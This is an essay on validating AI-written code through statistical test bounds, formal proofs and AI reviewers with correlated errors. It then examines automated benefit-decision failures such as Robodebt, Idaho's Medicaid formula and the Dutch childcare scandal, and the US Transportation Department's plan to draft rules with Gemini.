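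A team that can't read all its code has to choose which changes a person will read. *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) proposes giving agents only as much freedom as the team can easily and reliably check. An agent that corrects one kind of style violation every night can work alone, because an automatic check shows at once whether it succeeded. A person should still read changes to logins, billing and the interfaces that other companies' software depends on, where mistakes are serious and tests may miss them.

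Osmani and Horthy also want people to review the plan before an agent starts. At 300 lines an hour, a 200-line plan takes 40 minutes to read, and the 2,000 lines of code written from it take almost seven hours. A programmer who reads the plan learns what the agent should build and why, which is a large part of what Naur meant by the theory of a program. But the agent may not follow the plan, so the team still needs a way to check the code.

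Even careful programmers read less as agents improve. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (May 2026) admitted that he no longer reviewed every line, even in production code. He had begun to treat agents like another team in a large company, whose code he would inspect only if something went wrong. This made him uncomfortable because Claude Code, unlike a team, has no reputation to protect. He also saw a risk that each time unread code worked, he would become more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment.

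By August, Willison argued that reading every line of code had never been the most effective way to validate a change. He may well be right when it comes to finding bugs, since Anthropic's engineers had missed all of the past bugs that the company's automated reviewer later caught. But people also learn how a system works by reading its code, and they don't learn that from seeing tests pass.

### What a perfect test score can show

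Suppose the shop's agents run 300 scenarios and every one succeeds. If the scenarios are independent and the software fails in a fraction p of all uses, the chance that all 300 succeed is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. Statisticians would therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

The true failure rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 successes can't rule out a rate of nearly 1%, which would mean almost 10,000 failures in a million uses. For a shop, shipping that many duplicate toasters would be an expensive nuisance, but if a benefits office wrongly stopped that many payments, some people would be unable to pay their rent.

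The bound is roughly three divided by the number of scenarios. To lower it to one failure in a million, a team would need to run about three million scenarios without a failure. At 5,000 an hour, that would take 25 days of continuous running, so StrongDM's simulated services could make such a test practical.

The calculation assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of real use. If 300 scenarios all involve domestic customers, they don't test how the program handles customs duty. Running one scenario 20 times doesn't count as 20 independent tests either, because a program that mishandles an order once will often mishandle it every time.

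The bound also assumes that the judge recognises every failure. If the judge is a language model that misses one failure in five at random, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.25%. If it always misses a particular kind of failure, testing more scenarios will not reveal that kind.

Finally, the team must not have used the scenarios to choose the program. Suppose agents produce one version after another, each of which fails on a different 1% of inputs, and the team accepts the first to pass all 300 scenarios. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the first 20 versions will pass is about 63%. Keeping the scenarios secret doesn't prevent this if the agents learn the score and try again. The team needs fresh scenarios for the final check.

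AI-written code can pass a short test and still contain faults. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile from a set of radar points, a task researchers have used since the 1980s to study software faults. They took the 48 programs that passed all 200 preliminary tests and ran each on a million random inputs. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, but the other 21 did, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

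That program's failure rate was about 1%, within the 1.5% upper bound implied by 200 successful tests. It had roughly a 12% chance of passing them all, so its passing was not unusual.

### What no checking program can do

Testing can't prove that a program always behaves properly if it can receive infinitely many different inputs. A theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in the 1950s also implies that no checking program can correctly report, for every program, whether that program can ever send an order twice.

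Rice's theorem concerns properties of what programs do, rather than how their code looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no checker can give the right answer for every program. To see why this holds for sending duplicate orders, suppose a new program runs P, which can be any program that has nothing to do with orders, and then sends the same order twice. The new program sends a duplicate only if P finishes, so a perfect detector of duplicate orders could also tell whether any program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

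The theorem applies to AI systems however capable they become, and human readers can't decide every case either. It still allows checkers that sometimes return "don't know", or that reject some harmless programs to be sure of catching all the harmful ones. Rust's compiler works in the second way, rejecting ordinary code unless it can establish that the code uses memory safely. Sumner chose Rust for Bun partly because many of the old version's bugs were memory errors of a kind that this compiler catches.

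Programmers can also avoid the difficulty by limiting the inputs. If the shop accepts only whole-number orders up to 10,000, a computer can run the discount function on every possible order in a fraction of a second. Rice's theorem also does not rule out proving that a particular program is correct.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

In formal verification, a person or an AI system writes a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and a second program checks every step. The shop might want to prove that a discount is never negative and never larger than the order. The discount function returns zero, 5% or 10% of the order total, all of which lie between zero and the total, so the proof takes only a few lines. The proof covers every order, including sizes that nobody thought to test.

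But it does require the total to be zero or more. If the shop records a refund as an order of −50, the function returns a discount of 0, which is larger than −50. The checker would reject a proof that overlooked this, and the shop would discover an assumption that its tests of 50, 120 and 300 had not revealed.

A failed proof can also expose a decision that nobody has made. Suppose the shop adds the rule that a customer who buys more never pays less. No proof is possible, because an order of 99 costs 99 and an order of 100 costs 90. The shop has to decide whether to change the discount or drop the rule.

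The guarantee covers only what the specification states. If an agent rounds the threshold of 166 down to 160, the proof about the size of discounts still holds, even though customers abroad then have to pay duty. The checker would reject the change only if the specification also required a 10% discount wherever that brings an order under the customs limit. Someone would have to know about the limit to include that requirement.

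People therefore can't leave the specification entirely to the agent that writes the code. An agent told to produce verified software could prove that the discount function always returns a number, which is true but almost useless. A specification written in English also can't be used by a proof checker until someone translates it into mathematics, and the translation may be wrong. Willison notes that StrongDM published its coding agent in this form, as three documents that describe the software in detail and contain no code.

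The checker can contain faults too. Designers of systems such as Lean, a widely used proof checker, reduce this risk by having a small core program make the final check. Specialists can study this core, and others can reimplement it. Because the core checks every step, it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a mathematician or an unreliable AI system. Many users can rely on one well-examined checker, as they do on a popular compiler.

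A proof about a program also relies on assumptions about the systems around it. For example, a shop's software cannot ensure that every paid order reaches the warehouse if the warehouse's computer goes down and never comes back on. A proof that each order arrives exactly once would have to assume that the warehouse eventually responds and recognises repeated order numbers. The shop can check these assumptions only at the warehouse.

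Formal verification has worked well within such limits. In a 2011 study, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with random programs and found faults in every compiler they tried. The faults they found in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, were in parts that the proof did not cover.

### Whether people need to understand the proof

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people would never trust program proofs the way they trust mathematical theorems. They pointed out that mathematicians trust a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, simplified it and used the result elsewhere. Proofs about programs are long and tedious, so hardly anyone would want to do this with them. De Millo and colleagues also expected real specifications to be long and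 complicated, and proofs to go out of date as programs changed.

A mathematical result in October 2026 showed the difference between the two kinds of confidence. It concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a list of yes-or-no choices must satisfy a set of conditions. Each condition specifies answers for three of the choices, and at least one of those answers must be chosen. With 100 choices there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 31 digits. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method of solving such puzzles needs time that grows exponentially with the number of choices, and many other results depended on it.

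On 26 October, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of a key hypothesis in computer science (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). The refutation came with a proof that Lean had checked, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Mathematicians could thus know that the hypothesis was false before many of them understood why.

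This answers part of the 1979 objection. People no longer have to read a long proof to be confident that each step is valid, and an agent can write a new proof whenever the program changes. But the researchers could judge whether the machine had proved the right thing, because they had known the hypothesis for decades and could state it in a sentence. Someone who buys verified software would find this much harder. A benefits office's specification, for example, might fill hundreds of pages that only a few people have ever read.

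The other part of the objection still holds for most software. Researchers simplified the refutation because the result was famous and they wanted to know how it worked. Nobody is likely to do the same for the shop's retry code. That may not matter if the shop only wants to know whether the code meets its specification. But if the staff ever have to change the specification themselves, they will lack the understanding they would have gained from explaining the code to one another.

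### AI systems that review AI code

Most software has no formal proof of correctness, so many teams use a second AI system to review what the first one wrote. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI review should replace human review, because people who face large amounts of generated code approve it without real scrutiny. It proposes that independent agents review the code and that a person step in only when an agent is unsure or the change is especially risky.

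The value of this arrangement depends on how independent the reviewers are. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss 4% of faults (0.2 × 0.2), so 40 out of 1,000 get through. If they miss exactly the same faults, 200 get through and the second review adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) predicts that models from one family will be close to the second case because they share much of their training. It adds that a reviewer without a specification can only compare the code with itself.

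Reviewers can miss the same faults even without similar training, because some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose that half of all faults are obvious and each of two reviewers misses 40% of the rest, or 20% overall. Even if they work independently, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the hard faults. That is 8% of all faults, twice the 4% we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates (0.2 × 0.2).

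In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked three current Claude models to review 90 changes that agents had made to Django, a popular tool for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter checks showed that 55 were wrong. The models could read the surrounding code and run their own tests, but even the best one accepted 45% of the wrong changes.

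Two of the reviewers, Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort, accepted 26 and 28 of the 55 wrong changes, respectively. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have overlapped on about 24% of the changes. If Haiku had missed everything that Opus missed, they would have overlapped on 47%. They actually overlapped on 38%, or 21 changes, which is somewhat closer to the second figure than to the first.

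But some of those 21 may not have been mistakes. For 32 of the 55 changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so a reviewer could reasonably have approved them. The request clearly required it in only six cases, and Opus at medium effort approved just one of those. Across all the reviewers and settings, 111 of the 290 approvals of wrong changes described the defect. Those reviewers had noticed the problem but apparently decided that it didn't matter, and a precise specification would have left them less to decide.

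Older models also missed most faults in a different test. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, gave AI reviewers 174 past changes that had each introduced a known defect. The best systems, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects. A commercial reviewer from Google found only 8%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. Pereira and colleagues conclude that such tools should assist human reviewers rather than decide alone what a team merges. Newer models probably do better, but a team that judges a reviewer by how sensible its comments sound could badly overestimate how many faults it catches.

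Using a different model for the second review may help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the stronger of the other models. The improvement may therefore have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

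The clearest evidence of shared mistakes comes from Ron and colleagues' missile programs, although the agents in that study were writing code, not reviewing it. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 if they had failed independently. Many pairs of programs written by different agents, or in different programming languages, failed on exactly the same inputs.

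Most of the failures came from one geometric error. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. In the original 1986 experiment, 27 human programmers worked separately on the same task, and their failures also coincided far more often than chance would predict.

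When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures per million still fell from 387 to 131. A second AI reviewer is therefore probably worth having, especially since a review in Shen and colleagues' experiment cost only a few cents on average. But teams can't assume that the chance of both reviewers missing a flaw is the product of their separate miss rates.

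Checks that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. Rust's compiler rejects memory errors that an AI reviewer might overlook, but it can't detect mistakes such as sending a customer nine toasters. People can also divide the work. When Willison and a colleague fixed security flaws in Datasette, his database tool, one of them usually produced a test that exposed the flaw and the other produced the fix. Willison notes that two people looked at each problem, as well as agents running different models.

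### What people still have to understand

A team that uses all of these checks can leave much of its code unread, but somebody still has to know what the software is for. If customs abolish the limit that the shop's threshold is based on, every test and proof will still succeed, and only a person or an agent who knows why the threshold exists will realise that it has become pointless.

Someone also has to understand the specification well enough to notice what is missing. Reading it may not be enough, because a rule like "every paid order reaches the warehouse exactly once" seems complete until someone asks about an order that the customer cancels a minute later. People can look for such gaps by working through unusual cases by hand and comparing their answers with what the software does. At a benefits office, caseworkers should take part in this because they know which claimants don't fit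 the usual pattern.

The team also needs to know what its checks assume. For the shop, it could write down that the simulated warehouse always confirms messages, that the scenarios include only domestic customers, and that the same model wrote and reviewed the code. The team can use this list to decide where to look first when something goes wrong, and to recognize when an old result no longer applies, for instance because the shop has started selling abroad.

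Finally, people have to know how to stop the software and reverse what it has done. A cautious team releases a new version to a few users first. If the shop handles 10,000 orders a day and sends 1% of them through the new code, the new code handles 100 a day. A fault that affects one order in a hundred has about a 95% chance of appearing within three days, and by then it will have affected about three customers instead of 300. This works only if someone notices the failures, so the shop has to compare what customers ordered with what the warehouse sent.

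Going back to the old version can also cause damage. If the new code stores prices in cents and the old code expects whole euros, a shop that restores the old code without converting the stored data will charge 4,000 euros for a 40-euro toaster. A team can find such problems by rehearsing the reversal on a copy of its system before each major release, with someone other than the usual expert carrying it out.

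## Automated decision rules in public administration

Public offices automated decisions about benefits long before AI could write software, and courts and inquiries have documented in detail what happened when the rules were wrong. Some of the most harmful rules were simple, and some officials knew what was wrong with them. A lack of understanding therefore explains only part of what went wrong in Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Idaho's disability budgets, which critics often cite as warnings about algorithms that nobody understands.

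### Robodebt

Australia bases income support on a person's earnings in each fortnight, so that people get help when they earn little. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services tried to recover overpayments by comparing the earnings people had reported with totals in tax records. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated the programme. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains how the debts arose.

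The tax records showed what an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a whole year. If the person didn't answer the department's letter, or simply confirmed the total, the system spread the money evenly over the fortnights in that period.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits. She correctly reports earning nothing during that time. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. The system divides this by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits.

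Suppose also that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less half of any income above A$150 (the real rules were more complicated). She was entitled to the full A$550, but the averaged income would have entitled her to only 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$125. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in total. With the scheme's 10% penalty, she is billed A$6,077.50 even though she owes nothing.

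Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. But people tend to claim benefits when they are earning least, so their average income is usually higher than what they earned while on benefits. The errors therefore mostly disadvantaged them.

The department had compared the two sets of records for years, but only to pick about 20,000 files a year for an officer to examine. The officer contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact figures. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention"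 in calculating these debts or notifying people of them.

The rule was easy to understand, and experts objected to it from the start. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that income would be assessed the same way as before. The social policy professor Peter Whiteford, who warned about the error in 2017, told ANU Reporter that he had thought "they can't possibly have done that" (*Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*). Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals cancelled debts because averaging alone couldn't prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier to do because the tribunal didn't publish these decisions.

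Some officials also hid the problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one intentionally misled colleagues in another department who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during his 2017 investigation of the scheme. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. The Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers used his report to answer their critics. His investigation may therefore have prolonged the scheme.

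The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging in November 2019, after two people challenged their debts in court. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho's officials seem to have understood their own rule much less well. Medicaid, the state's publicly funded health care programme, gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for support at home. An assessor interviews each person and enters the answers into a program that calculates the budget.

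The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains that the program starts with a fixed amount, called the constant, and adds or subtracts money for each answer. One participant's budget started at $24,476.75. The program subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, which brought the budget to $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

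The state changed the formula in July 2011. According to the federal appeals court's ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (9th Cir. 2015), the state lowered the constant from $54,965.65 and stopped counting the need for help with mobility towards the budget. It also started to add money for some living situations, so the lower constant didn't necessarily mean a lower budget. But many people's budgets fell, and the letters they received gave only the new amount.

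In *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017), Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) who represented the participants, said people told him that the state had suddenly cut their support by 20% or 30%. When he asked why, the state said the formula was a trade secret. He sued and questioned officials under oath about how the assessments became dollar amounts. Each said that a colleague would know, until "everybody was pointing around in a circle".

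Eppink was not a neutral observer, but the court's findings support his account. The state had built the formula from 3,512 old records, of which only 733, about a fifth, were usable. One of the discarded records showed a budget of $24 million. The state knew it should recalculate the formula every year but hadn't done so, and it had never checked how many people received too little. Its staff estimated that the formula would give 10% to 15% of participants an inadequate budget. With about 3,600 participants, that would be 360 to 540 people.

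The state replied that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. But if ten people each receive $30,000, and nine need $25,000 while the tenth needs $60,000, the average need is $28,500. That is below the budget, yet the tenth person receives only half of what he needs.

Officials used to reconsider budgets on request, and they raised 62% of those they reviewed. People with inadequate budgets were presumably the most likely to ask, so this doesn't mean 62% of all budgets were too low. When the state abolished these reviews, it lost one of its best ways of finding errors.

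The court ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily, which violated their constitutional right to due process. It gave the state 90 days to submit four plans:

- to improve the formula and test it regularly
- to let participants see and use the assessment booklet when they appeal
- to make sure that everyone has a suitable person to help with an appeal
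- to define "health and safety", the grounds on which officials could raise a budget

Three months later, the court's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) also gave participants the right to inspect and copy the formula, the software and the data behind them. When the state later adopted a different assessment, a judge ruled that it had to disclose the new assessment's manual too if participants asked for it in an appeal, as Lutz (2023) reported in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*.

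A court halted the cuts within weeks of the lawsuit in 2012, but replacing the formula has taken far longer. The state agreed to finish a new system by 2020, then missed both that date and a final deadline of 2022, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*. In 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work, but the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page still listed the new system as unfinished in November 2025. In the meantime, each person keeps their highest budget since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. This protects people from cuts, but the state has gone years without a working method of matching budgets to needs.

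### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud and pushed many into poverty, or deeper into it. An algorithm helped select these families, but an ordinary legal rule determined the size of their debts.

The benefit covers part of a family's childcare costs and the parents pay the rest. For years, the tax office held that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their whole share were entitled to none of it. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year and the state pays 80%, or €8,000. A mother can prove she paid €1,800 of her €2,000 share. If the office had based her benefit on the €9,800 she could account for, she would have been entitled to €7,840 and had to repay €160. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay €8,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this rule until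 October 2019.

In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe used a method from safety engineering to look for ways that people, rules and machines at the tax office could cause harm through how they work together, rather than for one broken part. They found three.

Several divisions used the same database to record warnings about possible fraud but followed different standards. A caseworker who opened a file had trouble finding out who had entered, changed or acted on a warning.

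The tax office also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Risk models searched the office's data for suspicious cases and flagged any new warning about a person on the list to a caseworker. Until 2019, the office used data from the list to train and test those models, so old suspicions could lead to new ones. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

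Suppose 10,000 families are on a list for checks, 10,000 similar families are not, and 5% of each group have made a mistake on their forms. If caseworkers check every listed family but only one in twenty of the others, they will find 500 mistakes among the listed families and 25 among the rest. A model trained on these results that treats unchecked forms as correct will estimate that listed families are twenty times as likely to make a mistake, even though both groups have the same error rate.

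The third problem was a checkbox labelled "1x1". The office ticked it by default for people who had unknowingly submitted a faulty return, to show that a caseworker still needed to assess them. But staff at the national debt collection centre had the wrong information about the box and thought it meant proven fraud, so they believed these people had no right to a personal payment plan.

Enbergs and colleagues used a method designed to find coordination problems, and they don't estimate how many families each problem harmed. But given their analysis, it is hard to blame the scandal on an opaque model alone, because the debt collectors wouldn't have known what the "1x1" box meant even with a perfect explanation of every risk score.

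### Which failures were failures of comprehension?

| Rule | Did the officials using it understand it? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's averaging | Several did, and lawyers had warned them | Officials kept a rule despite knowing its flaws |
| Idaho's budget formula | Apparently none could explain it | Nobody checked a fairly simple formula |
| Dutch all-or-nothing repayment | Yes | Officials and judges kept a harsh rule |
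| Dutch "1x1" box | Debt collectors did not | Staff acted on the wrong meaning |

Officials in Idaho and at the Dutch debt collection centre did not understand their decision rules, though neither rule was too complicated for people to understand. Eppink's experts worked out Idaho's formula for about $50,000. The state could have paid for the same work, but each of its officials assumed that somebody else already understood the formula.

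Better comprehension would have done much less to prevent Robodebt or the all-or-nothing repayments. People who received Robodebt letters didn't know how the department had calculated their debts, and knowing would have helped them appeal. But the department already had legal advice and tribunal decisions explaining the error. It also had the power to stop the scheme, and chose not to until it was losing in court.

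A model used by the city of Rotterdam is closer to the popular idea of an incomprehensible algorithm. It scored people on long-term social assistance to decide whose benefits officials should re-examine, and it led to 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019. Journalists later found that it performed poorly and picked out people from vulnerable groups far too often. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (2026), by Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, examines whether tools that explain the model's scores would have made it safe.

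Buszydlik and colleagues concluded that explanation tools could have reduced only a small fraction of the dangers, and that several major ones would have remained even if people could have read the model directly. For example, the city trained the model on cases that officials had selected using their own judgement, so some groups were probably overrepresented in the data. An explanation of one person's score wouldn't have revealed this. The city's auditors also found in 2021 that nobody had clear responsibility for the whole system. Buszydlik and colleagues worked from published documents and didn't test any explanation tools, so their conclusion is about what the tools could have done at best.

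### How caseworkers use scores

Many agencies leave the final decision to a person who sees the machine's score, and laws increasingly require some human oversight. A study of real meetings in Colorado found that staff did almost the opposite of simply following the score. Such deference is a concern because complacency is common among people who supervise machines.

In Douglas County, teams of child welfare workers read reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. A computer model gives each child a score from 1 to 20 that predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), by Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, analyses transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the score. Teams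 with access discussed each report first, then looked at the score and made their final decision.

A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, a team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one worker urged the others to reconsider because nobody could rule out that the child's cuts came from abuse. In most other cases, workers welcomed scores that agreed with them and explained away those that didn't. They found mid-range scores unhelpful, and one worker called them "useless".

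Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72). This is a little surprising, because scores and decisions should agree somewhat if both reflect danger to the child, even if workers ignore the scores. One explanation is that the model uses only past records, so it can give a low score to a child with a new injury but no history, and a high score to a family whose old problems the agency has already investigated. The sample may also have been too small to detect a moderate association.

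Workers often had good reasons to disagree with the tool's score for a child's risk of removal from home, such as knowing that the family already had a social worker. But they also misunderstood the tool. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they hadn't read the materials. Several assumed that the score took account of parents' criminal records, which it didn't. They discussed only the score and ignored the percentage shown beside it. The highest score, 20, meant a 35% chance of removal, so about two-thirds of the children who received it would stay at home.

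The transcripts don't show who was right, because Eiermann and colleagues didn't track what happened to the children. The workers also knew researchers were recording them, and the tool was new. After five years of mostly sensible scores, they might defer to it more.

Other research suggests that workers' ability to question a score depends heavily on their workplace. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) studied staff at Polish job centres who used an algorithm that profiled unemployed people. She argues that earlier research focused too much on the mental shortcuts that lead people to over-rely on machines. She found that policy, the organisation, the staff's own professionalism and the technology itself also affected how well staff could oversee the algorithm.

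*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on a two-year study of an American child welfare agency. Caseworkers who were already short of time had to collect the information that the agency's algorithms needed and do extra "repair work" when the algorithms disrupted their procedures. One simple tool did lead to better outcomes for families, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly. An agency that buys a tool to save staff time may be unwilling to make that investment.

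### What makes it possible to override a rule

An official needs time to look at a case before she can disagree with a machine's output. The Colorado teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. Robodebt's designers planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments. At the old pace of 20,000 a year, this would have taken officers more than 43 years, so the expected savings depended on officers not looking at most of the cases.

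She also needs the authority to change the result. Idaho's hearing officers could send a case back to the department but couldn't raise a budget themselves, even when the mistake was obvious. Informal pressure can also weaken formal authority. One Colorado team that had decided not to investigate a report worried that a supervisor would overturn the decision "because of the score".

Training should cover what the score means and what it leaves out. A Colorado worker who knows that the model does not use the current report has good reason to give a fresh injury more weight than a low score. A worker who wrongly believes that the model counts criminal records may dismiss a high score because of that mistake. Neither worker needs to understand the statistics behind the model. For the Dutch debt collectors, one accurate sentence about the "1x1" box would have been enough.

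Finally, the official needs information about the case that the machine doesn't have. A Robodebt officer who saw only a woman's total income for the year could not tell whether she had worked all year or half of it, but her payslips would have shown this. If an agency shows its staff only a name and a score, they have no basis for disagreeing with the score.

Frontline staff may also notice when a rule keeps producing wrong results, but they can't fix the rule one case at a time. The Royal Commission recommended that the Australian agency consult these staff when designing new programmes and respond to their feedback. It also recommended that government departments publish their automated rules so that independent experts can examine them, and that the government consider setting up a body to audit such systems. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations in full or in principle.

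Publishing the rules would probably have exposed Robodebt's averaging earlier, since outsiders recognised the error as soon as they understood what the department was doing. But Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes. Publishing rules would also help less where officials and courts openly defend a harsh rule, as they did in the Netherlands.

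### The case for automated rules

Officials working without a formula also make mistakes and treat people unequally. Suppose two officials each decide 100 similar claims, and one approves 70 while the other approves 50. Some applicants are then denied benefits only because of which official handled their claim, whereas a fixed rule would treat them all alike.

Human judgement can be arbitrary, as it was in Idaho. When people appealed against the formula, one of two managers decided whether "health and safety" required a higher budget. Neither the law nor the department had defined the phrase, and one manager testified that she relied on her own judgement. People who lost weren't told why. Assessors also had to copy scores by hand from many pages onto worksheets, and an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. A better formula and automatic addition of the scores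 would have removed some of this unfairness.

Automated rules are also fast, which matters to someone waiting for money to pay the rent. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the Royal Commission as accepting that automation can make decisions more consistent, accurate and transparent "when done well". An agency can test a rule on thousands of past cases before using it, which it can't do with an official's intuition. If the rule is wrong, the agency can often find everyone it affected. Australia could identify the debts based on averaging and refund them in bulk. If thousands of officers had instead made mistakes for different reasons, it would have had to reopen each file to find them.

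But consistency and speed also spread mistakes. In September 2016, Robodebt expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, although nobody had properly evaluated the earlier pilots. At that volume, a rule that wrongly creates a debt in one case in a hundred would produce 200 false debts a week.

Bias is harder to compare. A model that doesn't know an applicant's name can't be biased by it, as a prejudiced official might be, but Rotterdam's model probably learned from officials' choices about whom to investigate. Replacing those officials with the model could have made their bias more uniform without removing it. To find out whether a rule is fairer than the people it replaces, an agency would have to test both on the same cases, preferably chosen at random so that earlier suspicions don't influence the result.

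Agencies can also automate some steps and leave others to people. In Australia before Robodebt, computers found the discrepancies and officers investigated them before raising a debt. This was slow, and the officers must have made mistakes too, but they could ask an employer for payslips before demanding money. An agency could let a computer approve straightforward claims immediately and require an official to examine the evidence before it refuses a claim or creates a debt. That would keep much of the speed and reserve officials' time for the people a mistake would hurt most.

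## Rules drafted by AI and legal duties of human review

Officials devised Robodebt's averaging themselves, and several of them knew what was wrong with it. The US Department of Transportation plans to have Google's Gemini model write most of the text of its regulations, including those on aircraft safety and gas pipelines. Department staff could then issue a rule without having worked out the reasons for it.

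### The Transportation Department's plan

ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026, using department records and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later said that a draft shouldn't take more than 20 minutes and that a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea. Complex rules normally take months or years. Zerzan said the department wanted rules that were "good enough" and didn't need them to be perfect or even very good.

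During the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed regulation, but one employee recalled that it lacked the regulatory text. Staff objected that the work requires expertise in the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could injure or kill people. One expected the job to shrink to proofreading "this machine product". The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people who could recognise a bad draft.

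Much of this account comes from anonymous employees, some of whom opposed the plan. The department may also have exaggerated its progress. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted its claim to be leading a federal effort, and one called the claim "very much a marketing thing". The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT AI Strategy Part III Compliance Plan* (2025) had acknowledged a gap in the technical capabilities needed to use AI on a large scale.

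There is little public information about what has happened since. By January the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule but had not published it. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report from August, the department uses AI agents to sort public comments on its proposals and detect their sentiment. That is a much smaller role than drafting. But Aida points out in *Ticking the Boxes* that current models imitate official prose very well, so outsiders might not notice if Gemini had written a published rule.

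### Choosing rules to repeal

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations. The tool would identify rules that no statute required and draft the documents to repeal them. DOGE estimated that repealing one section of a regulation took 36 hours of staff time and that AI would reduce this to 2.4 hours.

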